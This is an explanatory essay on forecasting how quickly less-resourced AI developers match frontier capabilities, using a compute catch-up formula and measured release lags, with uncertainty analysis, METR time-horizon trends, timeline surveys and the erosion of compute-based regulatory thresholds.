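t = ln(C/B) / (ln g + ln h)

As an example, let C be 10²⁶ FLOP and B be 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI assumed in a 2023 forecasting model that a dollar bought about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations, so these training runs would cost roughly $250 million and $2.5 million. A follower that spends the same amount every year still gets more compute if chips become cheaper, so the table also includes h = 1.3.

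| Catch-up rate g | Wait if h = 1 | Wait if h = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 6.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 3× | 4.2 years | 3.4 years |
| 10× | 2.0 years | 1.8 years |
| 20× | 1.5 years | 1.4 years |
| 50× | 1.2 years | 1.1 years |

The wait depends on the logarithm of the rate, so an error in the rate changes the wait most when the rate is low. With h = 1, raising g from 2 to 3 shortens the wait by almost two and a half years, while raising it from 20 to 50 shortens it by only about four months. In Epoch AI's collection of published estimates, the error bars run from about 1.1× to 300× a year. The same follower would wait 48 years at the lowest rate and 10 months at the highest.

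The formula has no minimum. It gives a wait of zero for a follower that can already afford C, although that team still has to write its software, prepare data and train the model. A team can do most of the preparation while it waits for the compute requirement to fall, so a better formula is

total time = the longer of t and preparation time, plus the final run

If preparation takes six months and the run takes three, a follower with equal compute needs nine months. At 10× a year, the follower with a hundredth of the leader's compute needs 2.25 years, because it waits two years, prepares during that time, and then does the three-month run.

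The catch-up rate also describes the most efficient developers, whose methods a follower may not know or be able to use. If a team needs three times as much compute as those developers, the estimate should use a third of its actual budget. This delays the estimated date by about six months at a catch-up rate of 10× per year, or by a year at 3× per year.

### The lag method

The lag method needs no compute figures:

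date of follower's arrival = date of first arrival + measured lag

For example, no open-weight model had matched GPT-6 Astra on AISI's hardest cyber range by early December 2026. GPT-6 Astra was released on September 3, so if open-weight models trail by the 4 to 7 months AISI has measured, the first match would come between January 3 and April 3, 2027. The wait could be longer if GPT-6 Astra was an unusually large jump, because the lags were measured on earlier models.

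To see what kind of follower these lags describe, one can solve the compute formula for the budget. At a catch-up rate of 10×, a five-month lag implies

C/B = 10^(5/12) ≈ 2.6

so the follower behaves as if it had about 40% of the leader's compute. At 3×, it behaves as if it had more than 60%. That describes a well-funded company, whereas the follower in the worked example has 1%.

Some companies catch up faster than the formula predicts. DeepSeek-R1 followed o1 after 4.3 months on an estimated tenth of the compute. The catch-up rate would have to be more than 600× a year to explain this on its own. More probably, the compute estimate for o1 is too high, DeepSeek gained an unusual amount from distillation and its own methods, or both.

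A poor project can also download a richer follower's model, so it gets the capability on the earlier of the dates given by the compute method and the lag method. At present, the lag method nearly always gives the earlier date. If the richer followers stopped publishing weights, or removed dangerous skills from their models before publishing them, a project with a hundredth of the leader's compute would wait years instead of months.

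### Testing the compute method on GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, and Epoch AI puts its training compute at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, which came out on December 26, 2024, was clearly better at programming and mathematics and took about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The ratio is about 6.1, and its natural logarithm is 1.80. With h = 1, since the test fixes the budget at what DeepSeek used, the method gives these dates:

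| Rate | Calculation | Predicted date |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.80 / 1.10 = 1.6 years | November 2024 |
| 10× | 1.80 / 2.30 = 0.8 years | December 2023 |
| 20× | 1.80 / 3.00 = 0.6 years | October 2023 |

The 3× forecast misses DeepSeek-V3 by less than two months, but DeepSeek-V3 gives only a minimum rate of 6.1^(1/1.79) ≈ 2.7× a year. The model did more than match GPT-4, and developers rarely train a model just to equal an old one, so someone could probably have matched GPT-4 on this budget sooner.

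A longer series suggests a faster rate. In the December 2025 analysis, the compute needed to score 20 on the Artificial Analysis index, just below GPT-4's score, fell by 8.6× a year between March 2023 and July 2025. At that rate, starting from GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the compute needed would fall about 150-fold over those 28 months, to roughly 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP.

For a follower with that much smaller budget, the 3× rate predicts a wait of 4.6 years, until October 2027, but the follower had caught up by July 2025. The 10× rate predicts May 2025, but its success is partly circular because the estimates behind it use many of the same models.

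The failure of the 3× rate is more informative because that estimate used data that ended in 2023. Even 5× a year, the top of its 95% interval, gives a date of April 2026, which is nine months too late. The interval covered uncertainty in the old trend but not the possibility of a new way to improve models, such as training them to reason.

### Carrying the uncertainty through

A single date does not show the uncertainty in the four inputs, so a forecaster can give each input a range, draw a random value from each range, calculate t, and repeat this thousands of times. The middle result is the median forecast, and the middle 80% of results form an 80% range.

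The ranges below are for the follower in the worked example. The range for g is Epoch AI's best guess, and the others are illustrative. Each is an 80% range, and each input follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The last column shows how much t changes when only that input varies and the others stay at their medians.

| Input | Median | 80% range | Resulting wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute first used, C | 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 to 2.2 years |
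| Follower's budget, B | 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²³ to 2 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 to 2.0 years |
| Budget growth, h | 1.4× | 1× to 2× | 1.5 to 2.0 years |
| Catch-up rate, g | 10× | 2× to 50× | 1.1 to 4.4 years |
| All four together | | | 1.0 to 4.7 years |

The median wait is 1.7 years. Almost all of the range comes from the catch-up rate, so better figures for the other inputs would hardly narrow it. In about 2% of draws, the compute requirement rises faster than the budget grows, and the follower never catches up. These draws have to count as very late arrivals, because dropping them or treating their negative values as early dates would make the forecast too early.

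The compute budget matters more when nobody knows who the follower is. At the median rates, a follower with 10²³ FLOP waits about 2.6 years, and one with 10²⁵ FLOP waits about 10 months. A forecast for "a small group" therefore needs to include an assumed budget.

The figure for C can be wrong for mundane reasons, such as differences in how sources count operations. When a developer doesn't disclose its training compute, Epoch AI estimates it either from the chips used and how long they ran or by counting the operations that training required. Epoch AI counts a combined multiplication and addition as two operations, so a source that counts it as one will report half as much compute for the same model.

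The simulation above draws each input independently, but real errors can be linked. Suppose outsiders have overestimated the compute of an early closed model threefold, and that the same model begins the two-year trend from which they estimated g. The true C is then 3.3 × 10²⁵, and the true catch-up rate is 10 / √3 ≈ 5.8× instead of 10×. With h = 1 the wait is

ln(33.3) / ln(5.8) ≈ 2.0 years

which is the same as before. The two mistakes cancel. A simulation that treated them as independent would include this error as if it could change the date.

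Other links between the inputs widen the range. A country cut off from new chips may have a budget that hardly grows and may also find it harder to adopt the latest methods. The wait is 4.2 years if g = 3 and h = 1, and 1.2 years if g = 20 and h = 2. The mixed cases fall in between, at 1.5 years for a high rate with a flat budget and 2.6 years for a low rate with a growing one. A simulation that varies the inputs separately will produce too many of these mixed cases and too few of the extreme results.

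### Measurement error and doubts about the trend

More data can reduce measurement error, but it can't show that a trend will continue. METR's time horizons are a good example of this difference because several people have checked them. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need to complete a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. A working year, about 2,000 hours, is log₂(2,000/27) ≈ 6.2 doublings away. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would get there around October 2028.

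The 27 hours could easily be wrong by a factor of two. In March, METR (2026) wrote that the choice of tasks often produced that much uncertainty in either direction. Reasonable alternative ways of fitting the curve lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

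A 2.3-fold error is only 1.2 doublings, so it moves the October 2028 date by about four months. The period used to fit the trend affects the date far more. In January, METR (2026) found a doubling time of 196.5 days over the whole record and 130.8 days from 2023 on. Starting from the same 27 hours, these rates reach a working year in March 2030 and February 2029, respectively.

These rates may not last. METR's earlier set of about 230 tasks had none longer than 30 hours, so a forecast about 2,000-hour tasks goes well beyond the range tested. Increasing the length of tasks AI can do by the same multiple may also become harder as tasks get longer. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much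 easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The recent acceleration may also be partly temporary. Developers could increase the compute for reinforcement learning quickly while it was a small part of their budgets, but once it is a large part, it can grow only as fast as the budgets do. Epoch AI found the acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers, and cautions that it may not extend to work that is harder to check.

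Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks are already a poor guide to how AI performs in real research. He compared a forecast time horizon of 26.7 hours in September, at 80% reliability, with figures from inside two companies. The forecast was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, which puts the internal horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes. OpenAI's internal horizon was also growing much more slowly than the forecasts. Naam's 26.7 hours was converted from general capability scores, so part of the gap may come from the conversion, and part may come from real tasks that nobody could do. Even so, a gap of more than a hundredfold is too large for the measurement errors above to explain, and is a good reason not to treat a benchmark date as the date when AI can do the corresponding job.

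Forecasters' own ranges have a mixed record. On January 14, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. By March 5, a new model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66), and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her forecast already looked much too conservative. November's horizon of 27 hours is close to her original median, so the forecast that one noisy result led her to doubt now looks good, although METR had changed the tasks in the meantime.

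### Forecasts of first arrival

The lag method needs the date when the capability first arrives, which must itself be forecast if nobody has the capability yet. The compute formula can provide that forecast if C is set to the compute the capability would need with today's methods and B to the largest training run anyone can afford today. The rate should then be the rate of progress at the frontier, not the catch-up rate.

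Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" is the best-known forecast of this kind. She estimated the compute needed for transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution, partly by comparison with the human brain and with evolution. She then projected when developers could afford that much compute, with a median of about 2050. She assumed that better methods would halve the compute needed every two to three years, an efficiency gain of only about 1.3× a year.

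That assumption matters a lot when the gap is large. Suppose, with invented figures, that in 2020 the capability needed 10 billion times as much compute as the largest existing run, and that the largest run's compute doubles every year.

| Yearly gain from better methods | Wait from 2020 | First arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 24 years | 2044 |
| 3× | 13 years | 2033 |
| 10× | 8 years | 2028 |

The requirement and the growth in compute are the same in each row, so the 16-year difference comes entirely from one assumption. Cotra's estimate of the requirement was at least as uncertain as the rate, so this difference alone doesn't justify moving her date to 2028.

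Epoch AI's 2023 model follows the same plan with more recent data. It estimates the requirement by asking how much training would make a model's scientific writing indistinguishable from an expert's, even to a judge who read a great deal of it. In each run, the simulation draws a requirement and growth rates for spending, chips and methods. It then finds the first year in which

spending × operations per dollar × efficiency gain > requirement

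Epoch's model caps the total gain from better methods, typically at around five orders of magnitude, because exponential progress can't go on indefinitely. The forecast probability for a given year is the share of the model's runs that have passed the requirement by then. With the final default settings, the median was 2029, but the 80% range ran from 2025 to 2084. Earlier settings gave a median of 2036. Epoch changed several inputs during 2023, including growth in spending and the rate of algorithmic progress, so no single one explains the seven-year shift. Epoch also warned that the results were extrapolations and did not represent its staff's overall views.

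Surveys of forecasters often give later dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong forecasting record) in 2047. The experts' middle 50% range was 2039 to 2065. These dates look hard to reconcile with METR's trend, which reaches tasks one working year long in 2028.

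But they describe different events. METR measures success on mostly technical tasks with clear answers. The survey asked about a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. More than half of the survey's panel must also agree that such a system exists. A model could do a year of programming by itself long before it met that standard in law, management and teaching.

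The survey's dates are also conditional on the event happening before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, so the overall chance by 2050 is closer to 40% than 50%.

The experts seem to have underestimated the pace of progress on software. They expected the longest horizon at 80% reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR estimated Mythos Preview's at 3.1 hours in May, while the survey was still open. Their median date for an 8-hour horizon at 80% reliability was 2030. If the 80% horizon also doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach 8 hours about five months after May. This is a reason to discount the experts' dates for automated programming or AI research, but only weak evidence about their date for every other occupation.

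Other forecasters react much more strongly to new measurements. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI ones. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of the project's forecasters, put even odds on this happening before 2029. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the whole team's expectation to 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown, in response to METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic. The new date depends heavily on that estimate, which has a wide range, so it is less firm than the shift suggests.

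Adding the lag of 4 to 7 months to a first arrival somewhere between 2039 and 2065 barely changes the range. The lag is useful mainly when a capability already exists or clearly soon will.

### How quickly a fixed compute threshold erodes

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need extra safeguards. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and California's law on frontier models applies above 10²⁶. The compute formula shows how soon a model below such a threshold can match one that was above it. The threshold L replaces the follower's budget, and h is 1 because the threshold doesn't move:

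t = ln(C/L) / ln g

| Older model's compute | g = 2 | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the threshold | 12 months | 8 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| 10 times the threshold | 40 months | 25 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| 100 times the threshold | 80 months | 50 months | 24 months | 14 months |

GPT-4 used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the European threshold. The formula predicts that an unregulated model could have matched it within 4 months at a rate of 10× a year, or 8 months at 3×. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months after GPT-4, clearly surpassed it with only a third of the threshold's compute. An earlier model may have done so with more compute.

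A compute threshold can also erode in steps. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning methods of late 2024 let developers get the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, the cost of pre-training a model falls from $200 million to $20 million, while post-training still costs $2 million. With these methods, a model planned at ten times a threshold would have needed compute just above the threshold to perform as well. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP doesn't reliably cover even the first model with a capability, since by Kaplan's account some of Anthropic's frontier models of 2026 took less compute than that.

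At the same time, a fixed threshold covers more and more models because training budgets grow. Epoch AI projects that tens to hundreds of models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030. Many of them will be far behind the frontier. Some models below the threshold will also be as capable as those that once worried lawmakers.

Enforcement also gets harder. Epoch AI looked for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP whose developers hadn't disclosed their compute. It first picked out models that scored at least as high on benchmarks as the lowest-scoring of three early models above that level, one of which was GPT-4. It then estimated each candidate's compute. These estimates matter more every year, because a score like GPT-4's is no longer evidence of a large training run.

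A legislature could lower the threshold each year to keep pace, but would need to know the catch-up rate. After three years, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would fall to about 1.3 × 10²⁵ at 2× a year and to 8 × 10²⁰ at 50×. At Epoch AI's central rate of 10×, it would fall to 10²³, low enough to cover GPT-3.
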